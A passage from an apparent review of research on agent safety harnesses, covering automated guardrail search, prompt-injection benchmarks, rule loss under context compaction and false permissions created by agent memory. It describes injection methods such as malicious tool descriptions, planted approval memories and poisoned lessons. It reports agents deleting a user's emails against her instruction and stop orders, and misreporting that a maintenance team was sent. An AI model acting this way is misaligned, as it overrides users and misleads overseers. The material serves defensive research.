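| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
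| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |

GLM-5.2 completed over 92% of the legitimate tasks in every harness, so its lower attack success rates did not come from doing less work. Moving from OpenClaw to Hermes more than halved its attack success rate but raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, so neither harness is safer for every model. The comparison doesn't identify which harness features caused the differences.

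Recognising an attack was often not enough to stop it. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, yet more than half of the attacks succeeded. To address this problem, Lin and colleagues linked SafeHarness's checks so that a detection restricts what the agent can do next, even if the model carries on.

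## EvoSafeHarness and SafeCoEvo: guardrails fitted to the model, the task and experience

Bai and colleagues found that a harness that helps one model can harm another, so a developer could fit the guardrails to each model and each kind of work. Doing this by hand for every combination would take a long time, and two research systems from September 2026 automate it. EvoSafeHarness searches for a harness before the agent goes into use and doesn't change it afterward, while SafeCoEvo revises its guardrails after every task.

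### How EvoSafeHarness searches

In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) search for a harness for one unchanged model in one domain, such as finance. The harness has two parts, a written policy and enforcement code. The policy sets out how the agent's model, and any LLM judges in the harness, should reason about trust and authorisation. The code determines what each model reads, which checks run, what the harness stores between steps, and whether a tool call goes ahead. They search over both parts because a policy works only if the model complies with it, while a fixed program can use only the safety concepts its programmers thought of.

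A coding model, by default Claude Opus 4.8, runs the search in a loop:

1. As the designer, it reads a description of the domain and the record of earlier attempts, then writes a new harness or revises an old one.
2. As the critic, it reviews the harness in a fresh session, without seeing the test tasks or the designer's reasoning. It sends back any rule that would stop working after a trivial change, such as a new file name.
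3. The harness goes through four stages of tests, from a check that the code loads to a full set of 30 tasks.
4. As the analyst, the coding model sorts the failures by type of attack and by the safety rule they broke, and notes which changes helped or hurt. The designer reads this log in the next round.

The search returns the harness with the highest score:

score = utility − attack success rate.

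The attack success rate covers indirect attacks, which arrive through content the agent reads, and direct attacks, in which the user asks for something harmful. Including utility stops the search from favouring a harness that refuses everything. The designer also sees separate results for legitimate tasks, direct attacks and indirect attacks, so it can tell whether a failure comes from an overcautious rule or a missing one.

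The critic guards against rules that fit only the tasks used in the search. Li and colleagues reran three searches without it, using Kimi-K2.5 as the agent's model. The unreviewed harnesses scored as well as or better than the reviewed ones on those tasks, but 9 to 31 points worse on new ones. In telecoms, a privacy check covered only two tools, which it identified by name, so it would have missed a tool with the same function but a different name. The finance result is harder to explain, because an audit found no such rules in either harness, yet the unreviewed one scored 18.6 points lower. Li and colleagues ran only one search of each kind per domain, so some of these gaps could be due to chance.

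One of the unreviewed searches also shows why review has to come before scoring. The designer detected on its own that its leading harness depended on particular file names, and wrote two more robust versions. The search kept the original because the new versions had the same score and cost more to run.

To save money, the search tests harnesses in stages. After the loading check, it runs each harness on 3 tasks, then 12, then 30, reusing the results of the previous stage each time. It drops a harness at the 12-task stage only if the results show with confidence that the harness is more than 10 points worse than no protection. When Li and colleagues replayed 22 sets of candidate harnesses, staged testing used 43.6% fewer tokens and selected the same harness every time.

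The failure log matters because many revisions make a harness worse. Of 68 revisions with complete scores before and after, 42 improved the score, 17 lowered it and 9 left it unchanged. The search begins with principles taken from existing defences, including CaMeL. Without these principles, scores on new tasks were about 10 to 12 points lower.

### Results for fifteen combinations of model and domain

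Li and colleagues ran the search for five models in three domains of the DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark: files on a computer, finance, and customer service for a telecoms company. Each domain had 60 tasks for the search and 100 new tasks for the final test. Of those 100, 30 were legitimate, 35 were direct attacks and 35 were indirect attacks. The table shows averages over all 15 combinations of model and domain.

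| Guardrails | Utility | Direct attack success rate | Indirect attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 50.9% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 69.7% | 44.3% | 31.1% |
| DRIFT | 77.1% | 49.3% | 35.2% |
| Progent | 56.4% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8% | 12.6% | 7.4% |

EvoSafeHarness reduced successful attacks from 479 to 105, out of 1,050. The reduction was statistically significant in 13 of the 15 combinations. The other two involved Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted nearly every attack in finance and telecoms even without EvoSafeHarness. With only 30 legitimate tasks per combination, none of the changes in utility was statistically significant.

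Even with protection, DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out 74.3% of direct attacks when working with files, down from 94.3% without it, a very poor result that the averages obscure. In telecoms, the average across models fell from 50.3% to 3.4%.

EvoSafeHarness did not reduce the success rate of some kinds of attack. Indirect attacks that made the agent send a scam to a client succeeded in 9 of 15 attempts, with or without it. The agent emails the person it was supposed to email, and the harm is in the content of the message, so a check on the tool and the recipient cannot detect it. Hong and colleagues found a similar limit when they sorted requirements by whether code could enforce them.

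The choice of designer also affects safety. When Li and colleagues tried four other models as the designer, again with Kimi-K2.5 as the agent's model, average utility stayed between 83% and 87%, but the attack success rate ranged from 5.2% to 17.6%. A developer who tries only one designer could therefore get a less safe harness than another designer would have produced.

### How fair is the comparison with CaMeL, DRIFT and Progent?

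Li and colleagues adapted each of the three rival defences to the benchmark once and used it unchanged for every model and domain. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses LLMs to plan the tool calls from the user's request, judge any departure from that plan, and find conflicting instructions in tool results so that the harness can mask them before they reach memory. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has an LLM write rules on which tools and arguments a task needs, and ordinary code checks every call against them.

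CaMeL trusts the user's request and was not built to stop harmful ones, so the direct attacks are not a fair test of it. DRIFT also takes its plan from the user's request, so the small reductions in direct attacks for both systems are expected.

The indirect attacks are closer to what CaMeL was designed to stop, so their 31.1% success rate against it is surprising. The original CaMeL replaces the agent loop, whereas Li and colleagues' version keeps CaMeL's two models and uses checks before and after each tool call to track untrusted data. That version may not preserve the original guarantee.

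The attacks could also explain part of the result. In one finance task, a malicious tool description turned the user's order to buy shares into an order to sell them. CaMeL's planner reads tool descriptions, so separating the planner from tool results would not stop this attack. Other attacks changed a quantity or the content of a message in an otherwise legitimate task, and CaMeL can stop these only if someone has written a suitable policy.

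Progent came close to EvoSafeHarness against attacks and did slightly better against indirect ones, but its utility was 23.4 points lower. Some of that gap may again come from how Li and colleagues adapted Progent. The current version of Progent can expand its rules during a task, with approval, when the agent discovers that it needs another tool. Li and colleagues describe their version as writing the rules from the user's request and enforcing them, and don't mention expanding them later. An agent restricted to the tools that seemed necessary at the start would fail many legitimate tasks.

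EvoSafeHarness also had practice tasks from each domain, and the other three did not. The table is good evidence that a fitted harness beats an unfitted one, but it doesn't show that an automatic search would beat an expert who tuned Progent on the same tasks. Li and colleagues' comparison with Meta-Harness, a general method for optimising harnesses, which they adapted to safety, is a better test of the search. On Agent-SafetyBench with GLM-5.2, Meta-Harness scored 47.3 and EvoSafeHarness scored 61.9. This suggests that the critic and the separate scoring improve results beyond what practice alone achieves, although the result is for one model.

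SafeHarness's original evaluation did not report how often it blocked legitimate work, but the Agent-SafetyBench tests also give some indication of this. Li and colleagues measured how often an agent under attack safely completed the tasks that it could complete safely. The average across three models was 61.6% without protection, 44.8% with their version of SafeHarness and 63.4% with EvoSafeHarness, so SafeHarness apparently prevented a lot of useful work. It did reduce the attack success rate from 17.2% to 10.5%, but EvoSafeHarness reduced it further, to 5.8%.

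### AgentDojo and an adaptive attacker

On AgentDojo, EvoSafeHarness had a utility of 82.8% and an attack success rate of zero, averaged over three models. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but its utility was 41.0%. Without protection, utility was 71.5% and the attack success rate was 27.4%.

The zero is imprecise because the number of tests is unclear. Li and colleagues say that the final test used 285 task-attack pairs, but some of the published rates, such as 89.7%, are impossible with 285 pairs and would fit 29 or 30. No successful attacks in 285 pairs would imply a true success rate of at most about 1%, but with 29 pairs the true rate could be as high as 10%. One of the three models, GLM-5.2, also resisted every attack without protection, so its result cannot show any security benefit.

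The search used only AgentDojo, but the same harnesses reached 75.0% utility on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer, more open-ended tasks, and again no attack succeeded. CaMeL completed none of these tasks. AgentDyn includes legitimate instructions from third parties, which an agent can't follow if it plans before reading them.

The guardrails raised utility above the level of an unprotected agent. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to reorder a shirt. The unprotected agent put the shirt in the cart and stopped to ask for confirmation, while the agent with the harness completed the purchase. Some of the extra utility may come from making the agent more willing to finish its work, which has little to do with stopping attacks. A harness that required confirmation before a purchase could have scored worse on this task and still been a reasonable choice.

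In the adaptive test, Li and colleagues kept the harness they had found for GLM-5.2 on Agent-SafetyBench unchanged and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrite each attack up to 16 times. After each attempt, the attacker received the agent's actions and the judge's verdict, which it could use in the next rewrite. The share of tasks with a successful attack rose from 10.7% to 17.9%.

The rise is modest, and the test was more demanding than the fixed attacks in the SafeHarness study. But the reported percentages match three and five successes in 28 tasks. If that was the sample, the true rate after 16 attempts could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 36%. The attacker was also a fairly weak model that could place text in only one part of the agent's context, so a stronger attacker with more options might do considerably better.

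### Different harnesses for different models and domains

Li and colleagues examined the harnesses that the searches produced. The table compares the main checks in three of them and the attack success rates before and after each was added.

| Model and domain | Main checks | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, files | A reminder that tool results are untrusted, and two LLM judgements: whether an action is harmful and whether it serves the task | 5.7% to 0.0% | 14.3% to 0.0% |
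| GLM-5, files | Fixed rules on dangerous commands, hidden locations and secret files, an LLM judgement on the scope of the task, and tracking of data after each call | 57.1% to 17.1% | 42.9% to 5.7% |
| GLM-5, finance | A ledger of trades, a check on where money is going, and an LLM judgement on the scope of other actions | 17.1% to 8.6% | 25.7% to 11.4% |

The two file harnesses protect against the same harm in different ways. For example, an injection might tell the agent to copy a file to a hidden folder as a "backup". Sonnet 4.6 rarely complies, so its harness mostly helps it judge the action. GLM-5 complies more often, so its harness has fixed rules that block the copy even if the model attempts it.

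The difference is sharper because the LLM judges in these harnesses are copies of the agent's own model. A model that misses an injection when acting as the agent will often miss it when acting as the judge. Only two of the 15 harnesses search incoming text for injected instructions, and both protect Sonnet 4.6. The others mainly check the agent's actions. In the share-trading example, the harness for Qwen3.7-plus never identified the malicious tool description, but it blocked the sale because the user had asked to buy.

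The domain determines what information the harness has to store. In the file system, a single command can cause damage, so the harness has to check what a command does and which files it touches. In finance, a series of trades can be unacceptable even if each trade is acceptable on its own. One example is wash trading, which is buying and selling the same asset to create a false impression of activity. A harness can detect it only by keeping a history of trades. The searches for all five models added some form of trade ledger in finance but not in the other domains.

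Orchestration also affected the design. In a telecoms harness for Kimi-K2.5, a limit on the number of changes failed because the agent could make several calls in parallel, and all of them passed the check before the counter increased. The designer fixed this by making the harness count each call before it ran. Testing the limit only with calls made one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

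The searches also removed guardrails. The designer added a general safety policy to the same telecoms harness, but it stopped no further attacks and reduced utility from 100% to 90% on the search tasks, so a later version left it out.

A fitted harness can still block legitimate work that its test tasks leave out. The finance harness for Kimi-K2.5 does not let an agent both sell an asset and pay an outside account, because together these actions can drain a customer's funds. But people often sell investments to pay for something. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark has no legitimate task of this kind, so the reported utility does not account for blocking it.

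They conclude that the domain determines which harms a harness must guard against and the model determines how. The pattern across 15 harnesses supports this, but they ran one search per combination and did not report swapping harnesses between models. Without a swap, it is hard to know whether Sonnet's harness would have failed to protect GLM-5 or the two searches found different solutions.

*HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that test. Its method tunes when a harness calls a monitoring model, how the monitor judges an action, and what happens afterwards. It first tries changes to each part and writes a guide to what works. A harness for the weaker Qwen3-8B did substantially worse on two of three benchmarks when it was tuned with a guide developed with DeepSeek-V4-Flash than with one developed for Qwen3-8B itself. Qwen3-8B did better as a monitor when the harness relied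 more on fixed rules, which fits the contrast between Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.

### SHE: revising the part that failed

EvoSafeHarness can rewrite an entire harness in each round. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, makes smaller changes. It divides the harness into a system prompt, a set of rules, a safety memory and a policy on tools. After a failure, an LLM identifies the harm, how the risk entered the agent and what the agent did wrong, then edits only the parts responsible. SHE keeps an edit only if the new harness is safer and no less useful on the practice tasks. It turns to the safety memory only for failures that persist after repeated edits to the other parts.

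Qu and colleagues used 15 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench for practice and 185 others for the final test, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model. The attack success rate fell from 34.6% without protection to 8.6% with the initial harness, and to 5.5% after 20 rounds of revision. Most of the reduction came from the initial harness. Revision had a larger effect on utility under attack, which fell from 38.7% without protection to 33.5% with the initial harness, then rose to 47.6% with the revised one.

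The revised harness also made three other models safer without further changes. This is some evidence that not every harness needs to be fitted to its model, although a harness made for the new model may still work better than a transferred one.

### SafeCoEvo: learning during use

SHE and EvoSafeHarness can both try the same tasks repeatedly. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that attempts each task only once. The system learns whether it acted safely after the task is over, so it can use that knowledge only on later tasks.

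SafeCoEvo learns at two speeds. After each task, an LLM that Cheng and colleagues call the evolution agent reads the record of what happened and may revise five parts of the harness:

- **Prompt:** general safety principles for the agent.
- **Memory:** short lessons from earlier failures.
- **Skills:** procedures for recurring situations.
- **Permissions:** lessons about which actions a user's request authorises.
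- **Guard policy:** instructions on how to interpret the verdicts of a separate guard model.

In one example, a user reports power cuts in the northern part of a city. The agent notes that it can't tell which grid serves that area, then picks one and acts on it. It also tells the user that it has sent a maintenance team, although its final check shows that no team has gone. The evolution agent adds two lessons to memory: the agent should not change critical infrastructure while the target is unclear, and it should report what its checks actually show.

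The guard model, a small LLM that labels events during a task as safe or unsafe, changes more slowly. In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues retrained it once, after 512 tasks. Training rewards correct verdicts and penalises wrong ones, most heavily when the model labels an unsafe event safe.

The unequal penalties affect how cautious the guard should be. Let *F* be the difference in reward between a correct verdict and a false alarm on a safe event, and *M* the difference between a correct verdict and a miss on an unsafe one. If the guard thinks an event is unsafe with probability *p*, it gets a higher expected reward by flagging the event when

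*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If *M* and *F* are equal, the guard should flag anything more likely than not to be unsafe. If *M* is twice *F*, it should flag anything whose probability of being unsafe is above one third.

Two further terms keep training stable. One limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of a verdict, and the other penalises the guard for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

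### The 1,024-task experiment

Cheng and colleagues tested SafeCoEvo on a stream of 1,024 tasks, 404 from Agent-SafetyBench and 620 from Agent Security Bench, which adds attacks to ordinary tasks. The agent's model was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table gives the results for the whole stream.

| Guardrails | Unsafe outcomes | Task success | Both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% | 19.2% |
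| Fixed guard model | 28.1% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| SafeHarness | 40.4% | 43.7% | 30.8% |
| SHE | 24.1% | 63.9% | 54.4% |
| SafeCoEvo with no updates | 28.4% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| SafeCoEvo with harness updates only | 18.0% | 75.2% | 67.2% |
| Full SafeCoEvo | 14.0% | 76.1% | 70.0% |

Updating the harness had a much larger effect than retraining the guard. It reduced unsafe outcomes by more than 10 points and raised task success by more than 31 points. Retraining could affect only the second half of the stream, where it reduced unsafe outcomes by a further 7.8 points.

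The setup of the comparison with SHE favours SafeCoEvo. Cheng and colleagues let SHE update after every task to fit the stream of tasks, but SHE was originally designed to test each edit on a set of practice tasks before accepting it. An agent that sees each task only once has no such set. SHE's result on the stream may therefore understate how well it works when a developer has time to test edits.

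Most of SafeCoEvo's advantage came from Agent Security Bench. On those tasks, the fixed guard reduced unsafe outcomes from 95.2% to 30.9%, but the agent completed almost none of the users' tasks. With the full system, 5.7% of outcomes were unsafe and the agent completed 80.7% of the tasks.

On Agent-SafetyBench, the fixed guard by itself did slightly better than the full system. With the guard alone, 24.1% of outcomes were unsafe, compared with 26.9% for the full system, and 62.1% of tasks were both safe and successful, compared with 59.9%.

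A separate test on 300 new tasks, with updates switched off, showed the same pattern. On 200 tasks from Agent Security Bench, in settings new to the system, no outcomes were unsafe and 88% of tasks succeeded. On 100 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, 23% of outcomes were unsafe, compared with 17% for the version without any learning. The six-task difference could be due to chance, and either way the result doesn't suggest that the lessons helped. After another round of guard training on the whole stream, the unsafe rate fell to 17%.

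Different kinds of learning probably help on the two benchmarks. Agent Security Bench uses the same general form of attack in many settings, so a lesson from one task can apply directly to the next. The tasks in Agent-SafetyBench are more varied, so a lesson about power grids may be useless for most of them or make the agent behave badly in a situation that only looks similar.

### Reliable feedback on what was unsafe

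Both EvoSafeHarness and SafeCoEvo rely on benchmarks to identify which outcomes were unsafe. SafeCoEvo's evolution agent receives the official verdict on each task, often with the judge's reasoning, and is instructed to treat the verdict as correct.

A company using an agent would not usually have such a verdict. Some failures are obvious, like the PocketOS deletion. But if an agent leaks a customer's details in an otherwise helpful email, the user may be satisfied and the leak may go unreported. SafeCoEvo would then record a safe and successful task, and the next round of training would reward the guard for approving the email. This is a serious obstacle to learning during use, because the guard most needs to learn from the failures that nobody notices.

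A company could use an LLM judge to supply the missing verdicts, but the system would then learn from the judge's errors. SHE's experiment already has this problem to some degree, because GPT-5.5 both judged the Agent-SafetyBench runs and wrote the edits. If it misunderstood a type of harm, it could write a bad rule and then score that rule as an improvement.

Even when feedback is consistent, a guardrail learns the safety standard behind it, whether or not that standard suits the people using the agent. In Qu and colleagues' main example, a user asks the agent to download the best note-taking app on their phone. Under the safety target, the agent may recommend an app but must not install one, so SHE learned to block installation. Some companies would want that rule, but others would see blocking the installation as a failure to do what the user explicitly asked.

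EvoSafeHarness is less exposed to these problems because it learns before deployment. A company could have people check the labels on 60 practice tasks per domain, which is far easier than checking every task a live agent performs. But a fixed harness can't respond to a new kind of attack until someone runs the search again.

The systems also differ in how much evidence supports each change. *Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which improves harnesses for mathematical problems, combines evidence from many failures because a single failure can be noisy, and it rejects any edit that makes other tasks worse. SHE also tests its edits. SafeCoEvo can write a lesson after one task, and its automatic check covers only the format of the edit. A bad lesson can therefore stay in use until later failures expose it, which may be one reason the lessons did not help on the new Agent-SafetyBench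 tasks.

### Protecting the lessons

Learning from experience gives attackers another target. SafeCoEvo's evolution agent reads the whole record of a task, including any malicious text. If that text shapes a lesson, later agents will read the lesson as safety guidance, with no sign that an attacker influenced it. The result could resemble Chu's refund example, in which a stored instruction caused harm six weeks later.

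Cheng and colleagues anticipate some of this risk. The evolution agent can write to only one folder and may edit only the five existing parts of the harness. Its instructions are to treat everything in the task record as data, store only lessons that official feedback supports, and leave out exact attack text and credentials. They also forbid lessons that teach the agent to get around a safety check.

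The rules about content are instructions in a prompt, so they depend on the evolution agent following them. A lesson could be correctly formatted and still wrongly describe an action as authorised. Cheng and colleagues do not report a test in which an attacker tries to plant such a lesson, so it is unclear how often these instructions would fail.

In the DRIFT paper, Li and colleagues warned that once a security policy can change during use, attackers can also target the process for changing it. DRIFT masks suspicious instructions before they enter memory. Doing the same in SafeCoEvo would reduce this risk, but an LLM has to find the instructions, and it will miss some.

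Progent offers stronger protection for permissions. When an LLM proposes new rules, a solver, which is ordinary code, checks whether they would allow any tool call that the old rules did not. If they would, the change needs explicit approval; otherwise, Progent applies it automatically. An attacker who deceives the LLM therefore can't expand the agent's permissions without that approval. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of updates needed approval, so a person could realistically review them, although a hurried reviewer might still approve a bad one.

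This check works because Progent writes its permissions as formal rules about tools and arguments. SafeCoEvo stores its permissions as sentences, and no solver can reliably determine whether a new sentence makes the agent more permissive. To use the same check, SafeCoEvo would have to change how its harness stores what it learns about permissions.

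## When memory and tool warnings disagree

A permission rule that exists only as a sentence, like those SafeCoEvo stores, can also drop out of an agent's context. This apparently happened in February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using the open-source agent OpenClaw to manage her email. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving old messages from some of her accounts when she asked it to check another inbox. According to posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she asked it only to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting the emails anyway.

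Yue sent three orders to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her Mac mini and killed the processes there. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails.

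Yue attributed the failure to context compaction, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary. The workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process. This is plausible but rests on her own account. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find and may have missed one. Compaction also doesn't readily explain why the agent ignored orders she sent after the deletions had started.

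### What compaction does to a rule

When a session approaches the limit on how much text the model can read, the harness usually compacts it by asking a model to write a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in that session. Developers design these summaries to keep the task going, so the summaries focus on goals, progress and next steps, and an instruction such as "Wait for my approval" is none of these. If the summary omits a file's contents, the agent can open the file again, but a user's instruction may exist only in the conversation.

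In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created Yue's situation with a different model, gpt-oss-120b. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not delete any until told to, compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

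The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. From the published counts, the agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had dropped the rule (37%). When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the next user message, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have persisted partly because a summary can also change the task. In one session they describe, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails, so even a restored rule would have conflicted with the agent's description of its job.

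Stronger models also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and about two were missing by the tenth. Yet summarizing more often barely changed the task scores of the two models with the largest context windows, so a developer who measured only task success could easily miss the problem. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

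*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what agents did after losing a rule. Across seven models, no agent broke a rule that was in the full context, but agents broke rules in 30% of runs after compaction. Without any rule, the rate was 47%. Violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit. They increased by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for rules against things models already tend to refuse, such as disclosing someone's personal data.

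The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was. In a smaller test with three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness left intact. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in memory and 33 when it was in a tool result.

The model that writes the summaries can also affect how often an agent breaks rules. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. There were only 15 runs of each kind, but the gap is large. A developer who switches to a cheaper summarising model may therefore weaken a guardrail.

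Both studies propose storing rules outside the summary. Wang and colleagues have a small model collect constraints from the user's messages in a separate list, which the harness adds back after compaction. This preserved over 90% of the constraints. Chen pins rules by having the harness reinsert them word for word each time. Pinning reduced violations to zero in the main experiment, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Pinning keeps the rule in the context, but the model still has to decide which text has authority. When a recent message impersonated the operator and claimed to replace the pinned rule, agents broke it in 17% of runs. Stating that only the operator could change the rule reduced this to 10%.

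### A warning against a remembered approval

*Weighing the Envelope* tests that decision. Han gave agents a tool that looked like a routine system check but sent private files to an attacker. The user asked for such a check without naming the tool. In some runs, the tool's description included a warning. In others, the agent's memory contained a false record that the user had approved the tool and that it needed no further review.

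The whole study evaluated 2,760 cells, each a single run under one set of conditions. It used three agent front ends (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code) and three models (GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3). The main experiment had 900 runs, 20 for each combination of front end, model and five warning and memory conditions. Another 1,080 runs varied the role of the tool, and the remaining 780 varied details such as the wording of the warning. Han sorted outcomes into four categories:

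- **A:** The agent refuses or doesn't call the harmful tool.
- **B:** The agent calls the tool, but no sensitive information reaches the attacker.
- **C:** The agent's own controls block the call or the transfer.
- **D:** The attacker receives sensitive information.

The breach rate measures how often the model failed to reject the tool, whether or not the attack succeeded:

breach rate = (B + C + D) / all runs.

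With neither a warning nor an approving memory, the breach rate was 90.6%. The memory alone raised it to 100%, while the warning alone reduced it to 9.4%. With both, the rate was 61.7%, and marking the memory as unverified reduced it to 4.4%. The table shows the results of the conflict for each model.

| Model | Warning only | Warning and approving memory | Warning and memory marked unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
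| GLM-5.3 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 18.3% | 78.3% | 13.3% |
| All three | 9.4% | 61.7% | 4.4% |

When a tool warning conflicts with memory, which one the agent follows depends on the model, because both are text in the same context and no code sets their priority. GLM-5.3 usually followed the warning, while the other two models usually followed the memory. The study doesn't explain why the models differ. Changing the front end changed the size of the effect but not its direction, with breach rates between 53.3% and 73.3% when the warning and memory conflicted.

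Testing a warning alone can mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a perfect score with only the warning, so a developer might have chosen it as the safest of the three, but it had the worst score once memory contradicted the warning. It also resisted pressure from the user much better than it resisted a stored approval. When a simulated user kept arguing for the check after the agent refused, the breach rate reached only 8.3%.

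Stronger approvals generally had more effect. Han tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Hermes with no memory and with four increasingly strong versions of the memory, and the breach rates were 0%, 0%, 20%, 50% and 95%. For MiniMax-M3, the rate dipped from 50% to 40% between two of the stronger versions. Han concludes that the relationship isn't always steady, but with 20 runs per version, the dip is a difference of two runs and could easily be chance.

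Category C never occurred in the main experiment, so no permission system or sandbox stopped an attack. The results therefore compare one piece of text with another. They don't show that memory can override a permission enforced by code.

### What the warning made agents do

The effective warning required the agent to inspect the tool's code before calling it, and to refuse if it couldn't. In Han's test on Claude Code, the breach rate was 10.0% with this warning, 86.7% with a shorter one that asked the agent to check only where the tool came from, and 96.7% with filler text of the same length and format as the full warning, so simply adding text to the description didn't help. Agents given the shorter warning read the tool's misleading description but not its code.

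These comparisons support requiring an inspection, but they don't separate its effect from that of the instruction to refuse by default. The warning would also be less useful for a tool on someone else's server, where the agent can't read the code. The agent would have to either refuse a possibly harmless tool or trust its description.

The same warning also made agents avoid harmless tools. With a harmless version of the system check, it reduced the share of runs in which agents called the tool from 92.8% to 51.7%. Task completion fell only from 98.9% to 96.7%, because agents mostly did the check with shell commands instead. When agents had both a harmful and a harmless tool, the warning reduced calls to the harmful one from 82.2% to 2.2%, but also reduced calls to the harmless one from 82.8% to 38.3%. Agents seem to have become wary of both tools more often than they worked out which was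 harmful. Permissions attached only to those tools would not have covered the shell commands agents used instead.

Avoiding the tool was harder when the task required it. In that experiment, the warning reduced the share of runs in which the attacker received sensitive information from 100% to 1.7%. However, 76.1% of the runs with the warning (137 of 180) had local leakage, where sensitive information appeared in the conversation, the reply or a file on the machine but did not reach the attacker. Only 34.4% of the runs with the warning completed the task.

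In 81 of the 137 runs with local leakage, the agent never called the harmful tool. It came across sensitive values while reading the tool's code, opening related files or looking for another way to do the task. In the other 56, it called the tool but prevented the transfer to the attacker. The warning addressed whether to trust the tool, but did not limit which files the agent could read while inspecting it.

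Local leakage is less serious than sending a secret to an attacker, but once a secret is in the context, a later tool call can send it elsewhere, or the harness can save it to memory. An information flow rule like FORGE's could stop a later transfer if the harness had labelled the files as sensitive. Restricting which files the agent can read would prevent the exposure.

### Memory as part of the permission system

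Han planted the false approvals, but agents can also create them without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studied this in simulated purchasing, cybersecurity and finance work. One model turned a history of permissions and changes into memory. Another model then used that memory to decide whether to act on a request, without seeing the original history. Ordinary code kept a hidden ledger of which actions the history actually allowed.

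In one case, a manager lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a supplier, then limits the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing record lists the supplier under both lunches and reception refreshments. That record grants no permission, but the memory model adds refreshments to the buyer's allowance. The second model then approves a $6,000 refreshment order that the manager never allowed.

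When the memory model updated structured records step by step, it created false permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. Once memory contained a false permission, the second model acted on it in 99.0% of trials. After Cerruti and colleagues replaced the faulty memory with a correct one, it carried out the forbidden action in only 1 of 390 trials. The two stages multiply:

unauthorised actions caused by memory = false permissions × share acted on.

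For purchasing, this gives 25.9% × 99.0%, or about 25.6% of unauthorised requests. The total rate of unauthorised action was 26.6%, so nearly all the failures started in memory. Changing the acting model changed the rate by less than one percentage point in each domain. The acting model could not detect that the permission was false, so following instructions more closely would not have helped.

Even a record of past actions can be stored as permission. When the experiment fed the agent's own action logs back into memory, the memory models created 171 permission records that cited only those logs. With neutral log entries, they created 4. An agent that performs an action once could therefore treat its own record as approval to repeat it.

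A remembered approval works as authorisation, even if the developer did not intend it to. Memory rules and tool permissions need to share a single record of what is currently allowed, which code checks before each tool call. Memory could still hold the user's preferences and past approvals, but nothing in memory could grant permission. If the user withdrew an approval, changing the permission record would be enough, even if an old note remained in memory.

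Lambert's approval gate has this property, since compaction cannot remove a rule in code and a remembered approval cannot authorise another call. As with PocketOS, the gate would have stopped Yue's agent only if it covered the command line, because the agent was deleting emails with terminal commands.

A single record is only as reliable as the process that writes it. Cerruti and colleagues logged permission changes and used ordinary code to calculate the current permissions from the log. This reduced unauthorised actions from 23.4% to 9.3%, but also reduced legitimate actions from 93.0% to 68.6%. An LLM still had to extract each change from the conversation, and it missed some grants and withdrawals. Recording an approval directly when the user clicks a button avoids this extraction step, but doesn't help with permissions that people give in emails and meetings.

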